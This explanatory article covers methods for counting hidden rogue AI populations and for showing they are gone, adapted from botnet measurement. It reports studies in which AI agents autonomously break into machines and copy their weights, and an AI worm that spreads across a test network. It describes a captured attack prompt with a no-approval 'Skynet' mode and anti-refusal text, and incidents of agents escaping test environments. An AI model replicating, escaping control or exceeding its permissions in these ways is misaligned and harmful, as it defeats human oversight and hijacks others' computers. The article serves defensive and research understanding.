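# Counting hidden rogue AI populations and certifying that they are gone

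## What is a rogue AI population, and has one been found?

A rogue AI is an AI system that keeps running and acting without the permission of anyone entitled to control it. The term covers both a program that criminals run on stolen computers and one that escaped from a laboratory on its own, regardless of motive. A rogue AI population is all the rogue AI systems active at a given time, including any copies they have made of themselves.

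Developers and safety researchers discuss such populations as a form of loss of control. If a system misbehaves on a known computer, the owner can shut that computer down, but if the system can copy itself to machines elsewhere, somebody has to find every copy, which requires some idea of how many there are. Nobody has confirmed a self-sustaining rogue AI population so far. Anyone who wants to estimate the size of one, or show that it is gone, has to borrow methods from people who count or rule out other hidden things, such as hijacked computers, wild animals, unnoticed infections and undeclared weapons. The first step is to decide what counts as one member of the population.

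### What counts as one

An AI agent is a model joined to software that lets it do things like run commands, open web pages, and log in to other computers. Someone counting rogue agents could count the agents themselves, the machines they occupy, the copies of the model's weights (the file of numbers, fixed in training, that makes up the model), or the people in charge.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count active AI systems, each made up of a model with its memory, tools and computing budget. They do not count machines, processes (the separate programs running on a computer) or API calls (requests that software sends to a model over the internet). A controlling agent and the helper agents it starts count as one system if they act as one. Copying the weights, seizing another computer or restarting on a new machine adds to the total only if it produces one more active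 system that can help to add others. Crawley and Tanaka took the idea partly from work on botnets, which are sets of infected computers that take orders from an attacker. Some botnet models separate computers that are merely infected from those that have joined the network.

The choice matters a good deal, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a criminal releases a self-copying agent, and a month later it has infected 1,000 machines. Fifty are servers powerful enough to run a language model, and each holds a full copy of the weights. Forty of these servers are running the model, each with one agent, and the other ten have not started it yet. The remaining 950 machines are devices such as cameras and routers. Of these, 300 run an agent program that sends its queries to one of the forty servers, and 650 only pass traffic along.

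| Unit | What goes into the total | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Every infected device | 1,000 |
| Active agent | 40 on servers, 300 on small devices | 340 |
| Copy of the weights | Every server holding the file, running or not | 50 |
| Operator | The criminal | 1 |

A prosecutor wants the last figure, and an internet provider that has to warn its customers wants the first. The 340 active agents matter for growth, because only active agents can make more. That number is also the hardest for an outsider to get, because a scan of the internet finds machines, and the 300 devices that run an agent may look much like the 650 that do not. The totals also fall at different speeds. If defenders clean one of the forty servers, the number of machines drops by one, but on average seven or eight other agents lose the model they depend on, at least until they find another server.

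Counting active agents is a good way to measure a population's size, but it is not enough to show that the population is gone. If defenders stopped all 340 agents, the population would be zero by Crawley and Tanaka's definition, but fifty files would remain on fifty disks, and anyone could start them. Counting the files instead does not help much. If the model is "open-weight", meaning that its developer has published the weights for anyone to download, the criminal's copy is identical to thousands of lawful ones, and zero copies is not a sensible goal.

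### Hosted models and local copies

The agents in the invented case bring their own model with them, but many agents do not. An essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes *personality self replicators*, which are agents in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source framework. They consist of a few text files and rely on a language model for their reasoning. Current frontier models would find it quite difficult to smuggle out their own weights and run them elsewhere, whereas a personality self replicator only has to copy its text files. But it depends more heavily on outside resources, especially continued access to a model.

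An agent that calls a commercial model leaves a trail, because its requests go to a company that holds an account or key for it, charges someone for the use, and can cut off access. An agent that runs its own copy of a model has no such company behind it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-spreading program built on a local model, which left no vendor's service for anyone to monitor or revoke. A local copy can still leave a trace when it arrives, because the weights run to gigabytes and have to be transferred from somewhere. According to Scripps News, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has proposed that internet providers look for such transfers, for example when a streaming box suddenly downloads several gigabytes.

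In a third arrangement, which falls between these two, an agent can use a model on a stranger's badly secured server. Any record of its requests is then held by the server's owner, who does not know there is anything to look for. No single set of records covers all three arrangements, so an estimate based on one company's logs covers only that company's share.

### How close replication is

In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at what is now the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for the ability to self-replicate. Their set of tests, RepliBench, splits self-replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on new computers and staying there. The models managed many of these components, but the researchers judged that none was a credible threat. RepliBench scored each component separately, and nobody had yet asked a model to do the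 whole sequence against a machine it first had to break into.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2026) tested whether models could replicate when told to. They set up two linked containers, which are sealed software environments that behave like separate computers. One held the agent, and the other ran a small website with one planted security hole and no further defences. A single prompt told the agent to break in, find the login details, and install a working copy of a model and its software on the second machine. A run succeeded when the new copy answered requests. The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's.

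| Model | Weights installed | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 16 of 59 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 9 of 124 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 | 12 of 82 |

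Palisade's headline percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. That is the right way to measure what a criminal could do, since a criminal can reword the prompt until it works. The experiment did not test whether a model would attempt self-replication unprompted. One outside expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* was struck by how fast the percentage rose, from 6% to 81% on Anthropic's models within a year.

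Palisade then placed Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada, gave it one prompt, and did not intervene again. It broke into a machine in the United States, installed a copy of itself and started it. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working. Each copy ran its model locally and needed nothing from outside. However, the agents had help that no real intruder gets. The researchers had set each machine's next target in advance, and every target had a known type of flaw and a data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

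Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, tested a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine) on something closer to an office network. They connected 33 Linux servers, Windows machines and small internet-connected devices in an isolated network and gave each host common vulnerabilities. The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics processor. In 15 separate seven-day runs, it on average gained elevated access to 23.1 hosts and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chain of copies was seven generations. When the worm reached a machine with a graphics processor, it installed the model there, and copies on weaker devices sent their queries to that machine, as in the invented case above. The worm also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training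 had ended.

The Toronto group deliberately left out features that would have hidden the worm, so the experiment does not show how visible a concealed one would be. It does weaken the older assumption that small models are not capable enough for this work. The researchers attribute the improvement to the software around the model, which supplied technical details that small models tend to lack.

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published experiments on much cheaper hardware, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes their limits. In the first, the company's researchers linked 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, costing about $55 each, and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across all of them at 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one). In the second, a 9-billion-parameter model got itself running on eight of nine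 unfamiliar types of hardware. In the third, an agent had to spread through eight simulated Android devices whose debugging ports were open and needed no password. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials, and seven in the other.

GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, though. Its 744 billion parameters take up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed a far smaller model on each device. None of the other open-weight models that Anthropic tried finished the sequence without its help. No model small enough to fit on the devices can do the job yet, but Anthropic expects models of around 30 billion parameters to do it by the end of 2026. That forecast extends a trend in general capability scores, and the tests behind it left out the security measures that a real worm would face.

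Even then the spread would be slow. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic estimates that a 9-billion-parameter model on such a machine would need 28 to 51 hours to set up one new host, while an ordinary worm needs seconds. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration" in the post, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was less critical and said that nobody yet knows how likely this is.

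Martin's criticism holds for the TV boxes but is weaker against the Palisade and Toronto results, in which the whole cycle worked with models that fit on the machines they captured. Those machines are servers with good graphics processors. These servers are scarcer than streaming boxes, and their owners are more likely to notice someone else using them.

### Growth on paper

Making one copy does not make a population that lasts. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided, set out a "rogue replication" threat model in 2024, concerned with autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such a group grows only while it gains members faster than it loses them, and Crawley and Tanaka give that condition a formula. Let N be the number of agents, q the chance that one agent's attempt to add others succeeds, κ the average number added by a success, μ the fraction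 of agents lost during the time an attempt takes, and τ that length of time. If the agents work separately, then

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

and the population grows only if q is greater than μ/κ. Palisade's figures can serve as an illustration. If q is one third, as for Qwen3.6-27B, and each success adds one agent, the population grows so long as defenders remove fewer than a third of the agents in the time that an attempt takes. The successful steps in the chain experiment averaged just under an hour, and few defenders work that fast. But q was one third against a planted flaw on a suitable machine. Against the ordinary run of computers on the internet it would be far lower, and no experiment has measured it.

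If agents pool their work, however, the chance of success p(N) rises with their number N. There can then be a critical size below which the group shrinks and above which it grows, even if no single agent improves. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. This makes estimates of the group's size useful in practice, since an estimate that is off by a factor of ten could lead to a prediction of decline for a group that is about to expand. Crawley and Tanaka present the model as a toy theory and do not claim to predict real numbers. They assume, for instance, that suitable computers never run short and that a large group is no easier to catch than a small one.

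Population figures that circulate in discussions of rogue AI come from hypothetical calculations and scenarios. Anthropic estimated what a botnet the size of Kimwolf, which infected more than two million devices at its peak, could do if it ran AI models. At fifteen devices per model, two million devices could run about 133,000 models at once, with the combined output of roughly 40 H100s, a data-centre processor Nvidia introduced in 2022. The instance counts in a rogue-replication variant of *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in story form, also describe an imagined timeline, and neither set of numbers is based on a sighting.

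### What has turned up outside the laboratory

On 21 October 2026, the cybersecurity company Symantec reported the nearest thing to a sighting of a rogue AI population. Over the summer, its researchers had run a honeypot, a decoy that attracts and records intruders, disguised as an unprotected AI service. An attack tool, treating the decoy as a real model, sent it a full set of working instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), these told the model to scan for targets, break into common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps and without asking a human for approval. The operators called the mode that skipped approval "Skynet". The instructions came with about 74 tools, including some for running a botnet, and a passage meant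 to persuade commercial models not to refuse.

Human operators launched this agent, and it ran on other people's models at their expense. The operators had no right to those models, so a working copy would fit the definition of a rogue AI. Symantec thought that the tools for finding more leaked keys and open services "point to a design meant to sustain itself", as quoted in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. The evidence supports only that design, not the existence of a population. The honeypot did not execute the attacker's tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026), so the researchers saw what the agent was supposed to do and not what it achieved. TechRadar's summary says the agent recruits new AI systems, but the article also notes that Symantec does not say how many victims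 the campaign compromised or how many attackers there were.

The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses, but this count does not measure the size of a rogue AI population. Most of the requests were probes for exposed AI services, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for configuration files, which any number of unrelated people could have sent. A second request, which carried a mining script, came from a different, rotated address a day after the agent's instructions. It is unclear whether the same operators sent it, and the addresses are not enough to tell.

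In other episodes, AI systems exceeded their permissions but did not establish themselves independently. Live Science mentions an experimental agent in China that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency. The OpenAI agents that attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face coordinated through a message board on OpenAI's own internal systems. Anthropic, which has as much reason as anyone to announce a full rogue replicator, said publicly in October that it had not yet seen one.

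### Control, elimination and eradication

Saying that no rogue AI population has been seen is a weaker claim than saying that none exists. Public health has separate terms for three other claims. Control means using continuing measures to keep a disease at a tolerable level. Elimination means that a defined area has no cases, but the measures continue because the disease could return from outside. Eradication is the permanent absence of new cases worldwide, after which the measures can stop.

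For rogue AI, elimination might mean that no rogue agent is active on one company's cloud or one country's networks, which someone with access to the records could at least begin to check. Eradication is a much stronger claim, because it would have to hold on computers that nobody monitors and last even though anyone can download an open-weight model and start again. Anthropic's advice to prepare for a world where replicators "are here to stay" is in effect advice to plan for control.

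How strongly a lack of sightings suggests that there are no rogue agents depends on the detection probability, the chance that a given method finds a given member of a population in a given period. If each rogue agent had a 1% chance of being noticed in any month, independently of the others, the chance of a month without sightings would be about 90% with ten agents and about 37% with a hundred. Nobody knows the real detection probability for rogue AI, and it would differ from method to method. Symantec's decoy caught an agent that was looking for exposed models to use, but it would have had almost no chance of catching one that ran its own copy of a model and had no reason to look for anyone else's.

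## How are infected computers counted when they report to a server?

Symantec's decoy could catch only an agent that happened to come across it. People who count botnets often have an advantage, because most infected computers have to report somewhere for orders. Defenders can take over that place and receive the connections meant for the controller on their own server, called a sinkhole. They then base their count on the sinkhole's log.

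### Taking over Torpig

Torpig was a program that stole bank details and passwords from Windows computers. *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, by Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, describes how researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, got infected computers to report to them in January 2009. Each infected computer, or bot, looked for its controller by calculating a domain name from the current date and trying it with the endings .com, .net and .biz. If none gave a valid answer, it tried a name that changed daily, and then a few names in its settings. This made the botnet hard to shut down, because blocking one name only sent the bots to the next. But every bot did the same calculation, so the researchers could take the program apart and work out which names the bots would look for in the coming weeks. The criminals had not bought those names yet, so the researchers bought the .com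 and .net versions for three weeks, starting on 25 January.

They then put a web server at those names. Each bot contacted it about every twenty minutes to upload the data it had stolen. The upload included the computer's operating system version, its country setting and an identifier that Torpig computed from the hard disk's model and serial number. The server logged all this with the time and the sender's internet address, and sent back a plain acknowledgement. Without that reply, the bots would have moved on to the .biz name, which the criminals already owned. The researchers sent no other instructions because they could not predict what a changed configuration might do to a computer in a place such as a hospital.

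From the outside, a sinkhole looks like a criminal's server, and on 31 January an abuse complaint led to the suspension of the .com name. Collection continued through the .net name until 4 February, giving the researchers ten days of data in total. That day the criminals used a separate channel, the program that had originally installed Torpig, to send out a new version that calculated its domain names differently.

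### Ever infected and active now

A total from a log like this is easy to misread. Abu Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues (2007), in *My Botnet is Bigger than Yours (Maybe, Better than Yours)*, attribute much of the confusion about botnet sizes to the lack of an agreed definition. They distinguish a botnet's footprint, every machine infected at any point in its lifetime, from its live population, the machines connected to the controller at the same moment. Among the botnets they tracked, footprints could exceed 100,000 machines while live populations were normally a few thousand, partly because the controllers' servers could not hold more and partly because bots kept joining and leaving.

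A sinkhole measures the part of the footprint that calls in during the observation. It cannot show how many machines would have been connected to the real controller at one time. Torpig's ten-day total included an estimated 49,294 machines infected while the researchers were watching, and some of the others may have been cleaned by the end. For rogue AI, the live population is the number to use in Crawley and Tanaka's growth formula. A footprint never falls, so it cannot show that a population is gone.

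### Addresses are not machines

Most botnets do not send an identifier as good as Torpig's, so the investigator has only internet addresses to count, which are a poor substitute. Many providers assign each customer an address from a pool and later replace it with another, so one machine appears in the log as several. This is called address churn. A home or office router commonly puts all the computers behind it on one public address, so several machines appear as one.

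The Torpig log contained both errors, and the identifiers made it possible to measure them. Over the ten days, 1,247,642 addresses contacted the server, and one machine changed address 694 times. To count machines, the researchers combined the disk identifier with the other details in each report, because about 2,000 identifiers had appeared with conflicting details. This gave 182,914 machines. They removed 114 that looked like other researchers' test systems or sent requests no real bot would send, which left 182,800. Counting addresses would have overstated the botnet's size nearly sevenfold.

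The size of the error depended on the customs of local providers:

| Country | Addresses | Infected machines | Addresses per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 383,077 | 46,508 | 8.24 |
| Germany | 325,816 | 24,413 | 13.35 |
| United States | 158,209 | 54,627 | 2.90 |
| Netherlands | 4,073 | 2,331 | 1.75 |

Italy and Germany had the largest infections when counted by address, but the United States had the most infected machines. The address count became less accurate over time because new addresses kept arriving at a steady 4,690 an hour, while more than three quarters of the new machines had appeared within the first 48 hours. Some machines shared an address, which reduced the overcount but did not eliminate it. In one group on private networks, 9,336 infected machines shared only 2,753 public addresses.

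In their 2007 study, Abu Rajab and colleagues counted 1,153,371 bots by user identifier but only 426,279 by address, the reverse of the pattern in Torpig. These botnets took orders in chat channels, where an identifier is more like a nickname than a serial number. The paper's abstract lists "cloning" among the obstacles to a good count. A bot that joins a channel under several names adds identifiers without adding a machine, while machines that share an address lower the address count. Neither figure accounts for machines that belonged to more than one botnet, or for churn, which is hard to judge when the chat servers disguise their members' addresses. So the smaller number is not necessarily more accurate. An identifier helps only if it stays with one machine and no other machine has the same one. Torpig's identifier came close to that because it depended on the hardware.

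Without a reliable identifier for each machine, investigators have to guess how many machines a set of addresses represents. After the security company FireEye disabled the Mega-D botnet, 487,430 addresses contacted its sinkhole in about five days. eWEEK reported that FireEye assumed 51% of these were distinct machines, which gave roughly 250,000, with a warning to treat the estimate sceptically. The ratio of machines to addresses found for the Torpig botnet would have given about 71,000, but that ratio came from a log twice as long, in which machines would have had more time to change address. FireEye saw at most 48,785 active bots in a single day.

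### Correcting for churn

The usual remedy is to count over a short window, before many machines have changed address. But a short window misses every machine that is switched off at the time, and in a worldwide botnet some machines are always off because it is night where they are. *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (Böck, Levin and colleagues, 2023) proposes CARDCount, a correction for windows of days or weeks. The method relies on providers, which tend to reassign addresses in predictable patterns.

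Suppose that every machine on a network keeps an address for a time d, and that the log covers a time T. An address can appear in the log if its assignment began at any moment from d before the window opened until the window closed, a span of d + T. A machine that stays online gets a new address every d, so on average it uses (d + T)/d addresses during the window. Dividing the number of addresses, A, by this figure gives the estimated number of machines, H:

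H = A × d/(d + T)

With 24-hour assignments and a seven-day window, one machine uses eight addresses, because the window nearly always cuts into an assignment at each end. Real networks mix long and short assignments, so CARDCount averages d/(d + T) over a sample of measured durations d, where T is the length of the window. It does this separately for each network and adds up the results. In the slides for the paper, Böck and colleagues estimate that seven addresses logged over a week on Deutsche Telekom's network, where about two thirds of assignments last 24 hours, represent 1.59 machines.

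To test the method, the researchers needed a population whose size they already knew. RIPE Atlas, a project that measures the internet, has volunteers plug small devices into their home networks, and each device has a permanent identifier. The researchers took about 1,800 of these devices in 39 networks, hid the identifiers, and tried to work out how many there were from the addresses. In the table, 1.00 means a perfect count. The last column simulates a monitor that sees only 30% of the devices in any given hour.

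| Method | 1 day | 7 days | 28 days | 7 days, partial view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct addresses | 1.14 | 2.06 | 5.12 | 1.98 |
| Most addresses active at once, network by network | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| CARDCount | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Counting the largest number of addresses active at once works best when the machines stay on and the monitor sees them all. Neither is likely with a botnet, and the method misses half the population when the monitor's view is partial. CARDCount's estimates hardly change under a partial view. It had an advantage in this test, though, because the address durations came from the same Atlas devices that the researchers were trying to count. When they changed the durations by two hours, the estimates barely moved, but larger errors had more effect.

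Estimates for real botnets can't be checked because the true number of infected machines is unknown. For Hajime, a botnet of household devices, Böck and colleagues estimated that 33,496 addresses seen over 28 days came from 7,269 machines. Those were only 1.5% of the addresses in the Hajime data, because the researchers had good figures on address duration for few of the networks. CARDCount also doesn't correct for shared addresses, and it gives brief infections less weight. If seven machines on a network that reassigns addresses daily are each infected for one day of the week, one after another, it reports about one machine. That is a fair estimate of how many were active on an average day, but far below the seven that were infected during the week.

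### Botnets without a central server

Criminals responded to takeovers of their servers by building peer-to-peer botnets, in which each machine keeps a list of other infected machines and passes commands along, so there is no single server to replace. Investigators can still use these lists to find bots in two ways. A crawler contacts a known bot, asks for its list, contacts the machines on it and continues until it finds no new machines. A sensor is a false member that investigators insert into the bots' lists, then wait for real members to contact.

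*SoK*, a 2013 study by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, compared crawlers with sensors on working botnets over the same 24 hours. On one version of a botnet called Sality, the crawler found 22,351 addresses, of which 8,244 answered, while the sensor recorded 912,090. Most infected machines sit behind a router that blocks incoming connections, so they can contact other machines but can't be contacted first. Sality bots left such machines off the lists they gave the crawler, and gave it only one entry at a time. The crawler therefore explored only a small, reachable minority, while the hidden majority contacted the sensor themselves.

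The gap between the crawler and sensor counts was much smaller on botnets that also listed unreachable machines. On one network of the ZeroAccess botnet, the crawler found 346,069 addresses and the sensor 438,511. But a crawler cannot check whether an entry is real if it cannot contact it, and many of ZeroAccess's entries were probably invalid. Rossow and colleagues placed the sensors three weeks in advance so that enough bots would know about them. All these totals are counts of addresses, and Sality's bots do not share an identifier that could be used to count machines instead.

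The Sality result is a warning for anyone who wants to show that a population is small. A crawler that had run out of new names would have seemed finished after finding only about 2% of the addresses that the sensor recorded.

### How long a population lasts without its controller

A sinkhole cuts the machines off from their controller without cleaning them. Researchers could observe the effects with Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Its bots tried 250 new domain names every day. A coalition of companies, researchers and domain registries registered or blocked all of these names, except for two slips in March 2009. One slip let the attackers update some bots to a version that generated 50,000 names a day. The coalition still largely kept control from the attackers, who gave up on the botnet.

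Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, examined the Conficker sinkhole's logs from February 2009 to September 2014. Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end. Infections in each country rose, levelled off around 2010 and then fell by a steady percentage each year, 37% in the median country. Countries with national centres for helping people clean their computers did no better than the others. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so its victims were even less likely than the average user to replace their computers. Two internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it. According to DomainTools, which sells data on internet domains, more than 700,000 infected addresses were still contacting the worm's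 servers nearly seven years after it appeared.

At the median rate, the number of infected machines halves about every eighteen months, so a million would take nearly thirty years to fall to one. The rate may not hold that long, but the calculation gives some idea of how long infections can remain after a botnet is disabled. Conficker survived for so long because it used almost none of its hosts' resources. A rogue agent running a large model would be easier to notice, but a small agent program that has lost contact with its model could sit unnoticed on a disk, much as Conficker did.

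Asghari and colleagues also had to deal with drops in their counts that could be mistaken for real declines in infections. They counted the average number of addresses per hour, which understates the total but treats countries with different rates of churn more fairly. This count sometimes dropped suddenly because part of the sinkhole had stopped working, so they removed those points. China's figures fell steeply in late 2010, and they suspected that machines had moved to a newer type of internet address that the sinkhole could not detect. They excluded Malaysia because its figures swung for months at a time, most likely when something in the country blocked the bots' traffic.

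### Who benefits from a large number

Honest counting methods can give very different totals, so people reporting a botnet's size have plenty of room to choose among them. In 2011 the European Network and Information Security Agency found that they have "a significant incentive for overestimation". Its report, summarised in *Botnet Sizes Exaggerated to Gain More Funding for Defenses* (Rashid, 2011), observed that a botnet's apparent size correlates with the chance of getting money to fight it. Common estimates at the time were 7 to 9 million machines for Conficker, over 13 million for Mariposa and 30 million for Bredolab, often with no explanation of the method used. The agency also pointed out that a small botnet with capable software can do severe damage.

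Companies' estimates of a botnet's size can differ for reasons other than salesmanship. Network Computing's *Flashback Shows Need For Better Botnet Measurements* describes how estimates of Flashback, a botnet of Macintosh computers, ranged from just over half a million to a million on a single day. Later, one company reported tens of thousands of infections while another still found 700,000. Much of that spread could come from companies observing the botnet from different places. But readers cannot tell whether a high figure comes from seeing more of the botnet or from counting generously unless the company also publishes what it counted, over what period, and how it converted addresses to machines.

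The same pressure would apply to estimates of rogue AI, possibly in both directions. A company selling defences gains from a large estimate, while a developer whose own model was spreading would probably prefer a small one and might be the only party with the records.

### Would rogue AI have a meeting point?

All of these methods require a meeting point that members have to contact, whether a server or a list of fellow members, and that defenders can take over or join. The Torpig paper calls these "rendezvous points". A criminal who releases rogue agents and wants to keep directing them will probably need one, for the same reasons botnet owners do. An agent that escaped without an operator has no orders to collect, so it may not need one.

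A rogue AI agent may need to call a model, and if it calls a commercial one, the company that runs the model already receives its requests. The researchers who studied the Torpig botnet had to buy domain names to receive the bots' reports. The company would have more trouble separating rogue agents from other users, because almost all its traffic comes from legitimate customers. Hardly anyone but a bot had reason to visit Torpig's domains, and the researchers had to discard only 114 machines from their count. Counting account keys would also produce the same errors as counting internet addresses. One agent with ten stolen keys would be counted as ten agents, and ten agents sharing a key would be counted as one.

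The Toronto worm's weaker copies relied on captured machines to run the model, and each of these machines was a small meeting point. Defenders who took one over could log the copies that depended on it but would learn nothing about the rest. Agents that pooled their work would have to find each other somehow, and a sensor might be able to join them as one joined Sality. Palisade's copies each ran their own model and did not work together, so a sinkhole would log none of them, however many there were.

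## What do internet-wide scans and unused addresses reveal?

Investigators can also look for machines that have no meeting point. They can send a message to every address on the internet and note the replies, which come from machines that accept connections from unknown senders. Or they can watch a block of unused addresses and record whatever arrives, which finds machines that try to connect to unknown addresses.

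### Probing every address

Most scans cover IPv4, the older type of internet address, because it has only about 4.3 billion addresses. Trying them all used to take weeks or many machines. *ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) described a program that could do this from one server in about 44 minutes. The program sends each address one packet, the opening message of an ordinary connection, on a chosen port (a numbered channel a computer uses for a particular service). If a service is listening on that port, the machine sends back an acknowledgement.

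Older tools were slower because they recorded every connection they attempted and retried the failures. ZMap keeps no such record and scans addresses in a scrambled order to avoid flooding any single network. It also puts a code in each packet that a genuine reply must return. The ZMap Project says a full scan takes five minutes on a faster connection.

A scan that sends one packet to each address misses some machines because packets get lost. When Durumeric and colleagues sent repeated probes to the same addresses, they stopped finding new machines after about eight tries, and the first try had found about 98% of the total. The number of replies also varied by about 3% with the time of day. These losses hardly matter for an estimate, but they matter more for a claim that nothing is left, because a single scan of 1,000 listening machines would miss about twenty. Repeating the scan would find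 most of those, but not machines on networks that ZMap skips because their owners have asked not to be scanned.

A reply shows only that a port is open, so researchers have to make a full connection to learn what is running there. Many computers never reply, and Heidemann, Pradkin and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Census and Survey of the Visible Internet (extended)* that many sit behind firewalls or on private addresses. A scan of a household therefore reaches the router but not the camera or laptop behind it.

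### Listening at unused addresses

A network telescope is a block of unused internet addresses whose incoming traffic researchers record. Because no machine uses these addresses, nobody has a legitimate reason to contact them. Some of the traffic comes from badly configured computers, and much of the rest comes from machines probing the internet for targets.

Suppose that a telescope holds a fraction f of all addresses and that an infected machine sends n probes to addresses chosen at random. Each probe has a chance 1 − f of missing the telescope, so all n miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance that the telescope records at least one probe is therefore

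P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

After 1,000 random probes, the chance that at least one has reached the telescope is about 98% if the telescope holds 1/256 of the address space and about 1.5% if it holds 1/65,536. *Through a Smaller Lens* (Degen, Kempen and colleagues) compared three working telescopes in April 2025. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to those telescopes' sizes.

| Telescope | Addresses monitored | Chance of detection after 1,000 probes | Probes needed for a 95% chance |
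|---|---|---|---|
| University of California San Diego | 10.9 million | 92% | about 1,200 |
| Merit Network | 476,000 | 10% | about 27,000 |
| SURF | 66,300 | 1.5% | about 194,000 |

Telescopes have been shrinking because IPv4 addresses are scarce and their owners want to use them. Over ten years, the San Diego telescope lost 34% of its addresses and Merit's lost 96%.

*Network Telescopes* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2004) converts the formula into waiting times. If a machine sends ten probes a second to random addresses, a telescope with 1/256 of the address space has a 95% chance of recording it within 1.3 minutes. Reaching the same probability takes 5.5 hours with 1/65,536 of the space, 58 days with 256 addresses, and more than 40 years with a single address.

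The formula assumes that a machine chooses each target at random from the whole address space, but many scanners do not. Degen and colleagues found that 37% of the source addresses they recorded contacted all three telescopes within an hour, which suggests broad scanning. But they cite a study of server logs from 2014 in which 30% of scans covered only particular parts of the internet.

Forged sender addresses can also inflate the count. During the week of the study, the San Diego telescope received two bursts of forged traffic, which peaked at 79 and 18 times the average number of apparent sources. Degen and colleagues removed both bursts. An investigator who missed them would have reported a huge population that did not exist.

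### Following Mirai

Mirai was a botnet of cameras, video recorders and home routers that appeared in August 2016. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues followed it for seven months with Merit's network telescope, which then monitored 4.7 million unused addresses. An infected device probed random addresses for a remote-login service and tried ten common pairs of usernames and passwords on any device that replied. If a pair worked, the infected device reported the new one to a server, and a separate program then infected that device.

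The researchers could separate these probes from other traffic because Mirai set each probe's 32-bit sequence number, which is normally random, equal to the address it was probing. They expected about 86 packets in their whole dataset to match by chance and found 116.2 billion.

The matching packets came from 55.4 million addresses. Antonakakis and colleagues did not use that total as the botnet's size, because address churn would have inflated it. Instead they counted the addresses that were actively scanning at the start of each hour and dropped any that had been silent for 20 minutes. This gives an estimate of the live population:

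| Time | Estimated infected devices |
|---|---|
| First minute, 1 August 2016 | 834 |
| After 10 minutes | 11,000 |
| After 20 hours | 64,500 |
| September 2016 | 200,000–300,000 |
| Late November 2016 | 600,000 |
| Late February 2017 | about 100,000 |

At first the botnet doubled about every 75 minutes. The November peak came after a new variant began to exploit a flaw in home routers. Even at that peak, the hourly count was about 1% of the number of addresses that sent Mirai probes over the seven months.

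Mirai's source code became public at the end of September 2016, and other criminals used it to build botnets. They changed the passwords and the targets but generally left the scanning code alone, so the telescope kept recording the devices they infected. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. If a criminal had rewritten the few lines that set the sequence number, the count would have left out that botnet's devices even though they were still infected.

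The later decline is also ambiguous. The number of infected devices detected on one network, Telefónica Colombia, fell by 98.5%, and the researchers suspected that network operators had taken action. The telescope would have recorded the same drop if an operator had blocked the outgoing probes without cleaning the devices.

### Using Mirai to measure churn

In *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Griffioen (2022) used a different quirk of Mirai to follow individual infections from one address to another. When Mirai starts, it picks two random numbers and puts them in every probe until the device restarts. If a pair disappears from one address and appears at another on the same network within two hours, the two addresses almost certainly belong to one device. If two pairs are active at one address at the same time, there are probably two devices behind one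 router, because Mirai closes the port it came in through, which prevents a second copy from infecting the same device.

Over nine months in 2018, a network telescope of about 65,000 unused addresses recorded 24 million infections on 12,112 networks, and about 4 million of those infections changed address. Griffioen calculated that these changes alone would make a count of addresses about 20% too high. Shared addresses had a larger effect in the other direction, so counting addresses found only 55% of the infections. On one small network, 287 infections shared a single address. The address count was correct on 27 of about 2,200 networks.

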